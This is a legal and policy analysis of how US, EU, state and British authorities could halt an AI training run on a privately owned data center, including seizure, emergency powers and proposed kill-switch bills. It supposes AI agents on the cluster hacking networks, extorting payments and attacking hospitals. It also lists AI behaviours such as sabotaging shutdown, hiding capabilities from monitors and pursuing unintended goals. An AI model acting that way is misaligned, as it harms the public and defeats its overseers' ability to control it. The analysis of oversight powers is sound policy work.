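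Now suppose that a Gulf state's investment fund owns 5 percent of the company and has lent it $1 billion, with the chips as security. The loan gives the fund a direct claim on the chips if the company doesn't repay, so the government no longer has to argue that a shareholder has an interest in them. The fund doesn't have to have done anything wrong, and its country can be a friendly one, because the act refers to "any foreign country or a national thereof".

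The president could declare a national emergency on the grounds that foreign intelligence services were trying to steal advanced AI weights, and then prohibit the use of these chips for the run. The order could take effect the same day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed it could face up to 20 years in prison. The order would stop the run directly, whether the power came from the grid or the turbines.

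| Power | All-American owner | Owner with the Gulf fund |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | No foreign interest in the property | Could forbid using the chips for the run, if the president identifies a foreign threat |
| Executive Order 13873 | No covered equipment | No covered equipment |
| 2026 grid equipment order | No covered equipment | No covered equipment |
| Section 706, radio | Could close a satellite or wireless link | The same |
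| Section 706, wire | Needs at least a threat of war | The same |

The owner with the foreign investor could still argue that the order was a pretext, because officials had feared the model itself, not foreign spies. The government's case would be much stronger if it had evidence of an attempt to steal the weights, or if the fund had asked for access to them.

The owner might try to escape the order by repaying the loan and buying out the fund. The president could prevent this for a time, because IEEPA also lets him block transfers of property in which a foreigner has an interest. The deal would then need a Treasury license. Officials would undermine the order if they used the separate law on foreign investment to make the fund sell its shares, because the sale would remove part of the foreign interest that the order requires.

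Renting machines elsewhere might not help the owner either, because the president could write the order to cover the saved weights as well as the chips, and forbid the company to continue the run on anyone's computers. But the loan is secured only on the chips, so the government would have to rely on the fund's 5 percent shareholding to reach the weights. The owner could contest whether that stake gives the fund any interest in the company's software.

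## Can the government seize the machines?

Officials who seize a cluster can stop the work without the owner's cooperation, but they need a legal basis. Criminal law provides the fastest one, since a judge can approve a seizure within hours if there is good reason to think someone used the machines in a crime. Requisition laws let the federal government take over private plants for national defense, but only to produce something, and only after the owner has refused an order for it. Without a crime or a statute, even the president could not lawfully send soldiers to close a cluster.

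### Search warrants

Rule 41 of the federal criminal rules governs search warrants. OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 41* allows a warrant for evidence of a crime or for property that someone used or meant to use in committing one. The judge must issue the warrant if there is probable cause, which means a fair probability based on sworn facts. The owner usually learns of the request only when agents arrive. The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule 41* gives agents up to 14 days to carry out the warrant, normally in the daytime, and allows the judge to let them take storage devices or copy the data.

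A worrying test result isn't a crime, so it wouldn't support a warrant, but hacking by AI agents running on the cluster might. The anti-hacking law requires intent, which would still be a problem for prosecutors, but they wouldn't have to prove it to get a warrant. They could rely on messages suggesting that an engineer knew about the hacking and let it continue. They wouldn't have to suspect the company, because in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) the Supreme Court allowed police to search premises whose owner was not a suspect.

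### Forfeiture

A warrant lets the government hold the machines temporarily, but keeping them permanently requires forfeiture, which transfers ownership. Under the federal anti-hacking law, a judge who sentences someone for hacking must order that person to forfeit any personal property they used to commit the crime. Personal property includes chips and servers but not the building. The order covers only the convicted person's own interest in the property, so prosecutors would have to convict the company that owns the machines, not just one of its engineers.

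Before trial, prosecutors can get a warrant to seize the machines if they show probable cause that a conviction would lead to forfeiture. They must also show that a court order against selling or moving the machines might not be enough to preserve them for the government. That could be hard to show for hundreds of thousands of chips in racks, since the warrant isn't meant to stop the owner from using them. Officials would do better with an ordinary Rule 41 warrant for property used in a crime.

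Civil forfeiture requires no conviction, because the government sues the property itself. It is a poor fit for hacking, because the main statute covers what someone earned from the crime but not the tools. In a money-laundering case, the government can take any property "involved in" the crime. If AI agents on the cluster extorted payments and company staff knowingly helped to hide the money, prosecutors could try to seize the machines this way.

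The government would then have to prove a substantial connection between the machines and the crime, under the U.S. Code's general rules for civil forfeiture. An owner can keep its property by proving that it didn't know about the crime, or that it did everything it reasonably could to stop the crime once it knew. A company that refused to pause the run after a break-in would struggle to prove either. A lender with a recorded claim on the chips also counts as an owner and can defend its share.

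While a civil case continues, the company can ask for the machines back, arguing that it can't operate without them. If officials don't return them within 15 days, the company can petition a court, which normally must decide within 30 days. The company has no right to early release if the machines are evidence or if it would probably use them to commit more crimes. The building has stronger protection, because the U.S. Code generally forbids the government to seize land or buildings before it wins the case, unless the judge first hears the owner or finds an emergency that lesser measures could not handle.

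Any forfeiture must also be roughly proportionate to the offense. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose crime was failing to declare it at the airport. In the worked case, the 250,000 chips that train the dangerous model would be worth $5 billion at $20,000 each, a very large penalty for a break-in that cost the victim a few million dollars to repair.

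### Earlier raids on data centers

The FBI has seized servers from data centers before. On April 2, 2009, agents entered Core IP Networks' data center in Dallas and apparently took every server there. *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reports that the facility housed equipment for about 50 businesses. Phone companies were reportedly among them, and some areas lost a service that helps emergency dispatchers locate callers. Core IP's chief executive said agents threatened to arrest customers who came to get their machines.

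The case concerned phone fraud. According to Data Center Knowledge, AT&T and Verizon said companies in another Dallas data center had cheated them out of millions of minutes of internet calls. The FBI had raided that data center three weeks earlier. Its operator counted more than 300 customers there.

Liquid Motors, a Core IP customer that managed inventory for car dealers, was not a target of the raid, but it lost all its servers and backup tapes and could no longer operate. Zetter (2009), in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*, reports that it asked a federal judge for a temporary restraining order to get them back. The judge refused after speaking privately with the agent who led the raid, who said that other people might have used the company's equipment for fraud. An AI company that was a suspect could expect even less sympathy in the first few days. An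 FBI spokesman told Zetter that the bureau would not have been involved in a merely civil dispute. *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) links the raid to a later indictment of 19 people.

In June 2011, FBI agents took servers from a Virginia data center used by DigitalOne, a Swiss web host. DigitalOne's chief executive said that the agents wanted one client's machines but took dozens of others too, and that at least 120 companies went offline (Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011)). An AI company's own cluster has no other tenants, so a raid there would do less of this damage, though it could still interrupt service for customers using the company's models.

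The best-known case is Megaupload, a file-sharing site that rented more than 1,100 servers from a hosting company called Carpathia. TorrentFreak's *1103 Megaupload Servers Still Gather Dust* (2014) says the government seized them in January 2012. *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012) denies this and says agents took servers offline, copied some of the data and left after about a week without keeping any machines. Copying all 1,103 would have taken about 22,000 hours of work.

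Megaupload's servers stayed in their racks, but the service never came back after a court froze the company's money. Prosecutors themselves described the end of the service as an apparent consequence of the freeze. Freezing an AI company's bank accounts might also stop a training run, but more slowly, because the company owns its chips and has no landlord to evict it. It could probably continue the run until its staff or gas supplier demanded payment.

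Megaupload's users fared badly. Kyle Goodwin, who made sports videos in Ohio, stored his work on the site. According to a filing on his behalf published by EFF, a digital-rights group, the government told Carpathia that it could delete the data but warned that giving anyone access might expose the company to liability. Carpathia put the cost of storing the servers at $9,000 a day. TorrentFreak's *Megaupload User Fears Complete Data Loss, Asks Court for Help* (2016) reports that Goodwin still didn't have his files nearly five years after the raid.

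Agents could not treat the worked case like the Dallas raid. At eight chips per server, the cluster's 375,000 chips would fill about 47,000 servers. Copying them at Megaupload's rate of 20 hours each would take 940,000 hours, so agents would probably copy only the shared storage that holds the weights and logs. Removing the servers would be just as impractical, because a typical eight-chip server weighs almost 290 pounds and the whole set about 6,700 tons. Sealing the machines in place would be much easier, and the civil forfeiture statute expressly allows it.

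### Requisition for national defense

The government can requisition property it needs, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. Title II of the Defense Production Act once let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defense if the need was immediate and he had tried other ways of getting them on fair terms. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953. The surviving parts of the act let the government place orders with a company but not take over its plant.

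A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the government to take over a company's plant. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president can order a company to supply articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president can "take immediate possession" of the plant and have a government agency operate it. Willful refusal is also a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

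This power is hard to use against a training run. Computing time may not count as an article or material. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the president must notify two congressional committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The run in the worked case would be over by then. The statute also lets either chamber of Congress block the order, but the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) probably makes that veto invalid.

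The president could avoid the wait by placing a smaller order, but the owner could fill it. At $3 per chip-hour, $25 million buys 8.3 million chip-hours. The owner could supply that in a week with the 50,000 chips it uses for small experiments, without slowing the dangerous run. Even if the owner refused and lost the site, the statute requires the government to operate the plant for production, not leave it idle.

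A second takeover statute, which PolicyRisk's *Industrial Mobilization* reproduces, has no waiting period but applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, and again the owner must first refuse to fill an order or to accept a reasonable price. During a war, the government could plausibly argue that a military AI model is a necessary supply, but it would still be taking the cluster to use it rather than to halt work there.

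Ordinary eminent domain doesn't give federal agencies a general power to seize the machines. An agency can acquire land on the day it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, but only if Congress has already authorized the acquisition. The procedure is also designed for land, so the agency could end up owning the building but not the chips.

### What a governor can commandeer

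State disaster laws may fit a shutdown better, because some don't require the state to use seized property to produce anything. In Texas, the governor can "commandeer or use any private property" if he finds it necessary to cope with a disaster. California's governor has a similar power in a declared emergency, and the state must pay reasonable value. Governors have mostly thought of these powers as a way to get supplies. In April 2020, for example, New York governor Andrew Cuomo announced that the National Guard would collect unused ventilators from hospitals, and promised to return them or pay for them.

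A governor would first have to declare a disaster. Texas law defines a disaster to include a cybersecurity event, and it covers imminent threats as well as damage that has already happened. Louisiana's governor declared an emergency in 2019 after ransomware attacks on several school districts, though he did not commandeer any computers. If agents from the cluster were disabling hospitals, a governor could reasonably claim that taking control of the site was necessary to cope with the disaster. If the governor had only a worrying test result, the owner would reply that nothing had happened yet and no specific attack was imminent.

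The governor's power also ends at the state line, so the governor could close the building but could not seize copies of the model stored in another state. The owner would sue the same day, and might well have the federal government's support if the military used the owner's models.

### Sending troops

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or a statute allows it. One such statute, the Insurrection Act, lets the president use troops when, for example, unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The troops can then enforce existing laws, but the act doesn't create new legal obligations for businesses.

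In 1957, a mob and the governor of Arkansas obstructed a federal court order to admit Black students to Central High School in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act and sent the 101st Airborne Division to enforce the order. Similarly, if a judge ordered an AI company to stop training and armed guards kept federal marshals out of the building, the president could plausibly send soldiers in. But an owner who merely declines an official's request has not obstructed any law. A president who sent soldiers in that case would have no statute authorizing it, as Truman had none in *Youngstown*.

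In August 1931, Texas governor Ross Sterling used the National Guard to shut privately owned oil wells. He had declared martial law in the East Texas oil field, where a glut had driven prices down to a few cents a barrel. The wells later reopened under production limits. When a federal court barred the state's regulator from enforcing these limits against some producers, Sterling had the Guard enforce them. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It accepted that a governor has wide discretion to judge an emergency, but held that courts can decide whether his measures exceed what the emergency allows. Troops had controlled the wells for about six months before a court stopped him, longer than many AI training runs last.

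### What the owner is owed

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. For a temporary taking, courts normally look at what the property would have rented for. During the Second World War, the Army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner market rent and also compensation for any lasting loss of customers, because the owner had no other plant from which to serve them.

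The government must compensate the owner of a seized business even if the owner's managers keep running it. In 1943 the government took nominal control of the country's coal mines to end a strike, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking. Pewee recovered $2,241.26, the part of its losses caused by wage changes the government had ordered.

Suppose the government takes 200,000 chips for 30 days, which is 144 million chip-hours. Rental prices have risen sharply this year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian-language article citing the firm Silicon Data, put Nvidia's H100 close to $3 an hour in August and its newer B200 at about $5.50 to $5.80. The cloud company Nebius charges more for on-demand rentals, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

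| Chip and price | Per chip-hour | Rent for 200,000 chips over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, market rate | $3.00 | $432 million |
| H100, Nebius list price | $4.50 | $648 million |
| B200, market rate | $5.50 to $5.80 | $792 million to $835 million |
| B200, Nebius list price | $8.50 | $1.22 billion |

A court would probably award something closer to the market rates, because few customers would pay list price for a lease this large. The award could be lower still, at $288 million, if the court used the $2 bulk price assumed for the rated order. But $2 may now be too low, because Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents have risen 35 percent since January. The owner might also claim for customers who left during the month, as the laundry did, but it probably could not recover the profits it lost by releasing its next model late.

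Officials can avoid most of the compensation that a seizure would require by ordering the owner to stop work instead of taking the site. Gold mine owners sued for compensation after the War Production Board closed their mines in 1942, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. An AI company could still argue that a long shutdown destroyed the value of its property, but its claim would be much weaker than that of a company whose data center the government was running.

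The government also owes no compensation for property it lawfully takes through forfeiture, and usually none for property it holds as evidence. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim from an innocent drug distributor whose medicines had expired while prosecutors kept them for a trial. AI chips lose value more slowly than those medicines did, but a model held under seal for a year could be obsolete when the owner gets it back.

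The government may also owe no compensation when it destroys property to avert public danger. In 1849, the chief official of San Francisco had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading, and the state's supreme court later held that he owed the owner nothing. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), after the Army destroyed oil facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In 2023, an appeals court held that a Texas city did not have to pay for a house that police had wrecked while pursuing an armed fugitive, because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm to people.

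An official who cut the cluster's power in the middle of a deadly attack would have a good claim to this exception. It would be much harder to apply to a month-long closure based on a forecast, since the official would have time to go to court. If the president took the site without legal authority, the owner might not get compensation either. The Court noted in *Youngstown* that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners can recover money for an unlawful seizure, which gives a judge another reason to end the seizure quickly.

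### Switching off a 500 MW site

Agents who control the building still need people who know how to shut it down. Pulling the main breakers would stop the computing at once, but it could corrupt files that investigators need. The grid would lose 200 MW of demand in an instant, and safety equipment would have to stop the turbines within seconds. An orderly shutdown would go roughly as follows:

1. Disconnect the outside network, so that nobody can send the weights elsewhere or interfere remotely.
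2. Stop the training job and copy the weights and logs to storage that the agents control.
3. Warn the utility, then power down the racks in groups while the cooling pumps keep running.
4. Shut down the turbines and lock out the backup generators so that they do not start automatically.

The owner's engineers are best qualified to do this, but some may be suspects or refuse to help. Agents could bring in equipment suppliers, contractors or staff from the national laboratories, who run large supercomputers. However, El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, draws only about 30 MW, much less than the largest AI data centers. Outsiders would also need the site's drawings and passwords, and could lose days without them.

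Seizing the cluster wouldn't affect copies of the model held elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Someone could send a copy over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Agents would need a separate warrant for each place they knew about. If someone has used technology to conceal where the data is, Rule 41 lets a judge authorize a remote search outside the judge's own district, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. In 2021, a judge relied on Rule 41 to let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers, so a court might allow agents to delete a hidden copy of a dangerous model. The rule wouldn't give them the same power over a server abroad.

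An injunction is more useful than a seizure for obtaining copies of an AI model, because a judge can order the company to list and hand over every copy.

### The worked case with agents at the door

If AI agents running on the cluster have broken into a federal network, the FBI could probably get a warrant within a day or two. It would bring its own technicians, take the training run offline and copy the weights. If it followed the Megaupload example and left after a week, the owner could resume from its last saved copy, with 60 days of training still to do. To keep the run stopped, the FBI would have to hold the chips as property used in the crime. The owner would ask for them back, and the judge would probably want to know whether an order to stop the run would be enough.

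If officials have only a worrying test result, they have no crime to investigate and no refused military order. The table compares the options and their estimated timing.

| Route | What officials need | When the run stops | What the owner is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause of a crime | Within days, for perhaps a week | Usually nothing |
| Warrant to hold the chips | Probable cause that someone used them in the crime | Within days, possibly for months | Usually nothing |
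| Selective Service Act | A refused order for military articles | After 60 days or more for a large order | Rent |
| Wartime takeover | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Within days of the refusal | Rent |
| Governor's commandeering power | A declared disaster under state law | The same day, until a judge intervenes | Usually payment under state law |
| Troops alone | No statute authorizes it | The same day, until a judge intervenes | Uncertain |

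In the test-result case, only the powers in the last two rows could stop the run before it finished. The owner would have strong grounds to challenge both, though the governor could at least cite a statute.

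## Do laws written for AI contain a power to stop?

European law lets officials take an AI model off the market but mostly does not regulate training. US state laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. No federal statute lets an official halt AI work on the grounds that the AI itself is dangerous. Two bills in Congress would create such a power, and one clearly covers training.

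### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks. A model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

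Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a "request", but under Article 101 a developer that ignores one can face a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

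These powers probably don't cover a new model in training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The Commission could argue otherwise, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage risks from "development" as well as use, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If a company already sold a model in Europe and was training it further, the Commission could perhaps ask the company to suspend that training. The argument would be much harder to apply to a model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

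A company could also obey a withdrawal request by leaving the European market and keeping the model in service elsewhere. Article 93 does not let the Commission close a data center, even one in Europe.

### The American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue developers above the revenue threshold for up to $1 million per violation.

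SB 53 doesn't itself let the attorney general seek an injunction to halt AI work. He might get one under the unfair competition law, which lets a judge stop unlawful business practices and which LASST is using against OpenAI. If a company's framework promised to pause training after a certain test result, breaking that promise would violate SB 53, so a judge could plausibly order the company to keep it. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

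New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and left penalties as the main means of enforcement. The attorney general still has a general power to seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

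Illinois has passed SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes on advanced AI. Rep. Lieu's office describes the three states' laws as covering oversight, transparency and accountability. Neither description mentions a power to halt AI work.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so the state laws remain in force unless a court rules otherwise.

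California nearly adopted a much stronger law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping the training itself. Operators of large clusters would have had to be able to shut down the machines their customers were using. An owner with no outside customers would still have had the developer's duty. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on their own. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, not by whether they were used in risky settings, and so might miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

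At the federal level, companies have only made promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so officials could not enforce it against an owner that refused to stop.

### Britain

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a much broader emergency power than any American president has by statute. The government can make emergency regulations through the King, or a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious harm. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. That wording would cover a regulation that stopped a training run and sealed the machines.

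But there must be an emergency, such as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or disruption of energy, money or health services. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, the need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The regulations must also be proportionate. They last at most 30 days and lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Britain didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers could probably use it if agents from a British cluster were disabling hospitals, but a worrying test result alone would rarely show that an emergency was about to occur.

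The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give the technology secretary a more specific power to direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security. The government gave isolating a high-risk system as an example. As introduced, the bill would regulate data centers of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if the company runs the site only for its own use, so a 500 MW owned cluster would qualify. Because the power is meant to protect important networks from being compromised, ministers could use it more easily against agents that had taken over part of the data center's own network than against a training run that was working as the owner intended.

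### The AI Kill Switch Act

Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models before the Commerce Department used export law against his company in June. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a similar power.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to act after a "covered incident". The secretary would work through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. One of these things must already have happened, outside structured testing:

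- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

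The last of these is very broad. A model that ignored an operator's instruction at a power plant could qualify even if no harm followed. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The department would have to update these definitions by rule every year, so it could widen them.

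The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop serving a model, cut off its users and shut it down. An emergency order could require any of these steps, which don't include stopping a training run or cutting electricity. Under the bill, an order "may include" the listed steps, so the department could argue that it may also order others. An AI company would reply that Congress wrote about deployed systems throughout the bill.

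A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check, visiting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force during the review. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of receiving it. After notice and a hearing, a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The attorney general could also sue for an injunction.

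### The argument over a switch

The bill's sponsors argue that no law requires developers to be able to shut down their own models, and that the government has no clear procedure for ordering a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and that the bill would address both that problem and the Hugging Face attack. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies with reliable controls will win more customers and release products faster.

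The bill fits neither of those events well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an outside company's servers aren't one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. In Anthropic's case, officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. A person who misuses a model doesn't necessarily cause any of the four kinds of incident.

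Another objection is that an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could turn off a model that hospitals or banks rely on. Lieu and Moran's design reduces this risk because the company keeps the switch and carries out the order itself, so there is no government remote control to steal. Developers also already have similar controls, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models within hours. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require companies to prepare a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

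Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. His point about the technology is reasonable, although the Hugging Face attack makes it less reassuring. The legal problem remains, because a system that its owner can easily switch off is still dangerous if the owner refuses. The German broadcaster DW points out that the bill would still rely on companies to cooperate.

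In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a weaker bill that would have required a switch but let companies decide when to use it. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and wanted a committee to study the problem first. Lieu and Moran's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most such products, unless their maker had built them on one of the largest models and earned a great deal from them.

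### A bill that covers training

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has attracted less attention as a kill switch but is more useful against a company's own cluster. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. It would apply to any company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, even one with no customers or revenue.

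The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan's summary defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This standard seems easier to meet than the *Winter* test for an injunction, because the risk must be present or near but the harm doesn't have to be probable.

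An order would proceed in two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
2. While that order is still in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order based on written findings. This lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding.

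The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one would be a crime. The order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the company evade it, including a cloud provider that agreed to finish the run. It would also cover altered versions of the model.

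The July version would grant one power but bar federal officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not use IEEPA or an export letter on that ground, though officials could still enforce pollution or hacking laws for their ordinary purposes.

### Congress since the election

Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on November 18, and he wants his bill passed before the party takes over in January, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, a member will have to reintroduce it.

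Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while her November outline would let them keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues say that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not published new bill text, so the emergency power could still change.

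Moran and two Democrats lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress during AI incidents. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for AI safety laws but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

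### Who would carry out the order?

Colgan and colleagues complain that proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a shutdown. This is partly unfair to Lieu and Moran, whose bill would make companies build a working shutdown mechanism before an emergency, preserve evidence and let inspectors check the result. These practical steps would help a company that was willing to stop its system but no longer knew how.

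The criticism is right about the later steps of escalation. The secretary could send an order only to the AI company, not to a data center landlord, an internet carrier or a utility. If the company refused or its switch failed, the government would have to go to court, because the bill wouldn't authorize agents to enter the building and turn off the machines.

The bill would also work poorly in the white paper's example, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and loses control of it. That firm probably wouldn't earn $500 million from the model, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The original developer might be covered but couldn't shut down the copy, because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines running it. A defiant owner of a single cluster is easier to deal with, because it can carry out a shutdown order and the main problem is making it obey.

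### The worked case under the two bills

Suppose the July versions of both bills were already law in the worked case, where officials have a worrying test result for a model that is still in training.

| Situation | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying result in a structured test | No covered incident, so no order | A provisional order could stop the run the same day |
| Agents from the run break into a federal network | Possible order, but the owner could say the unreleased model isn't covered | The same, with stronger evidence |
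| A model in service goes out of control | An order could withdraw it | An order could withdraw it if the risk is catastrophic |
| Owner defies the order for 60 days | Up to $1.2 billion in fines | Up to $600 million for one continuing violation, and possible prosecution |

The FRONTIER Act would cover the owner, whose training run is well above the 10^26 threshold. If the commerce secretary used both stages in full, the orders could hold up the run for 135 days without a renewal. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days and no other order replaced it, the owner could resume the run with 60 days of training left.

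Even the larger fine might not deter the owner, because it is close to the value of the computing. Renting the run's 250,000 chips for 60 days at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1.1 billion. The government might still need a judge to enforce the order through contempt, but it would have a statute that plainly authorized the order, which it lacks today.

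## Does owning the hardware weaken state control?

Owning a cluster protects a company from private cutoffs but takes away few of the state's legal powers, because hardly any of them depend on who owns the chips. Officials mainly lose the possible help of a cloud provider, which can stop a customer's work without the customer's consent and can sometimes give investigators records or a copy of the model before the customer finds out.

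To compare owning with renting, suppose a cloud provider owns the 500 MW site in the worked case, including the turbines and diesel generators, and the developer rents all 375,000 chips and uses 250,000 of them for the dangerous run. As before, officials have a worrying test result and the developer refuses to stop the run.

### The case that ownership weakens control

The argument has four premises:

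1. A cloud provider is a separate company that can stop the work without the developer's consent.
2. It keeps records that officials can obtain.
3. It may report a danger that the developer denies.
4. An owner is the only company that officials can order to stop the computing, and it can refuse, go to court and generate its own power.

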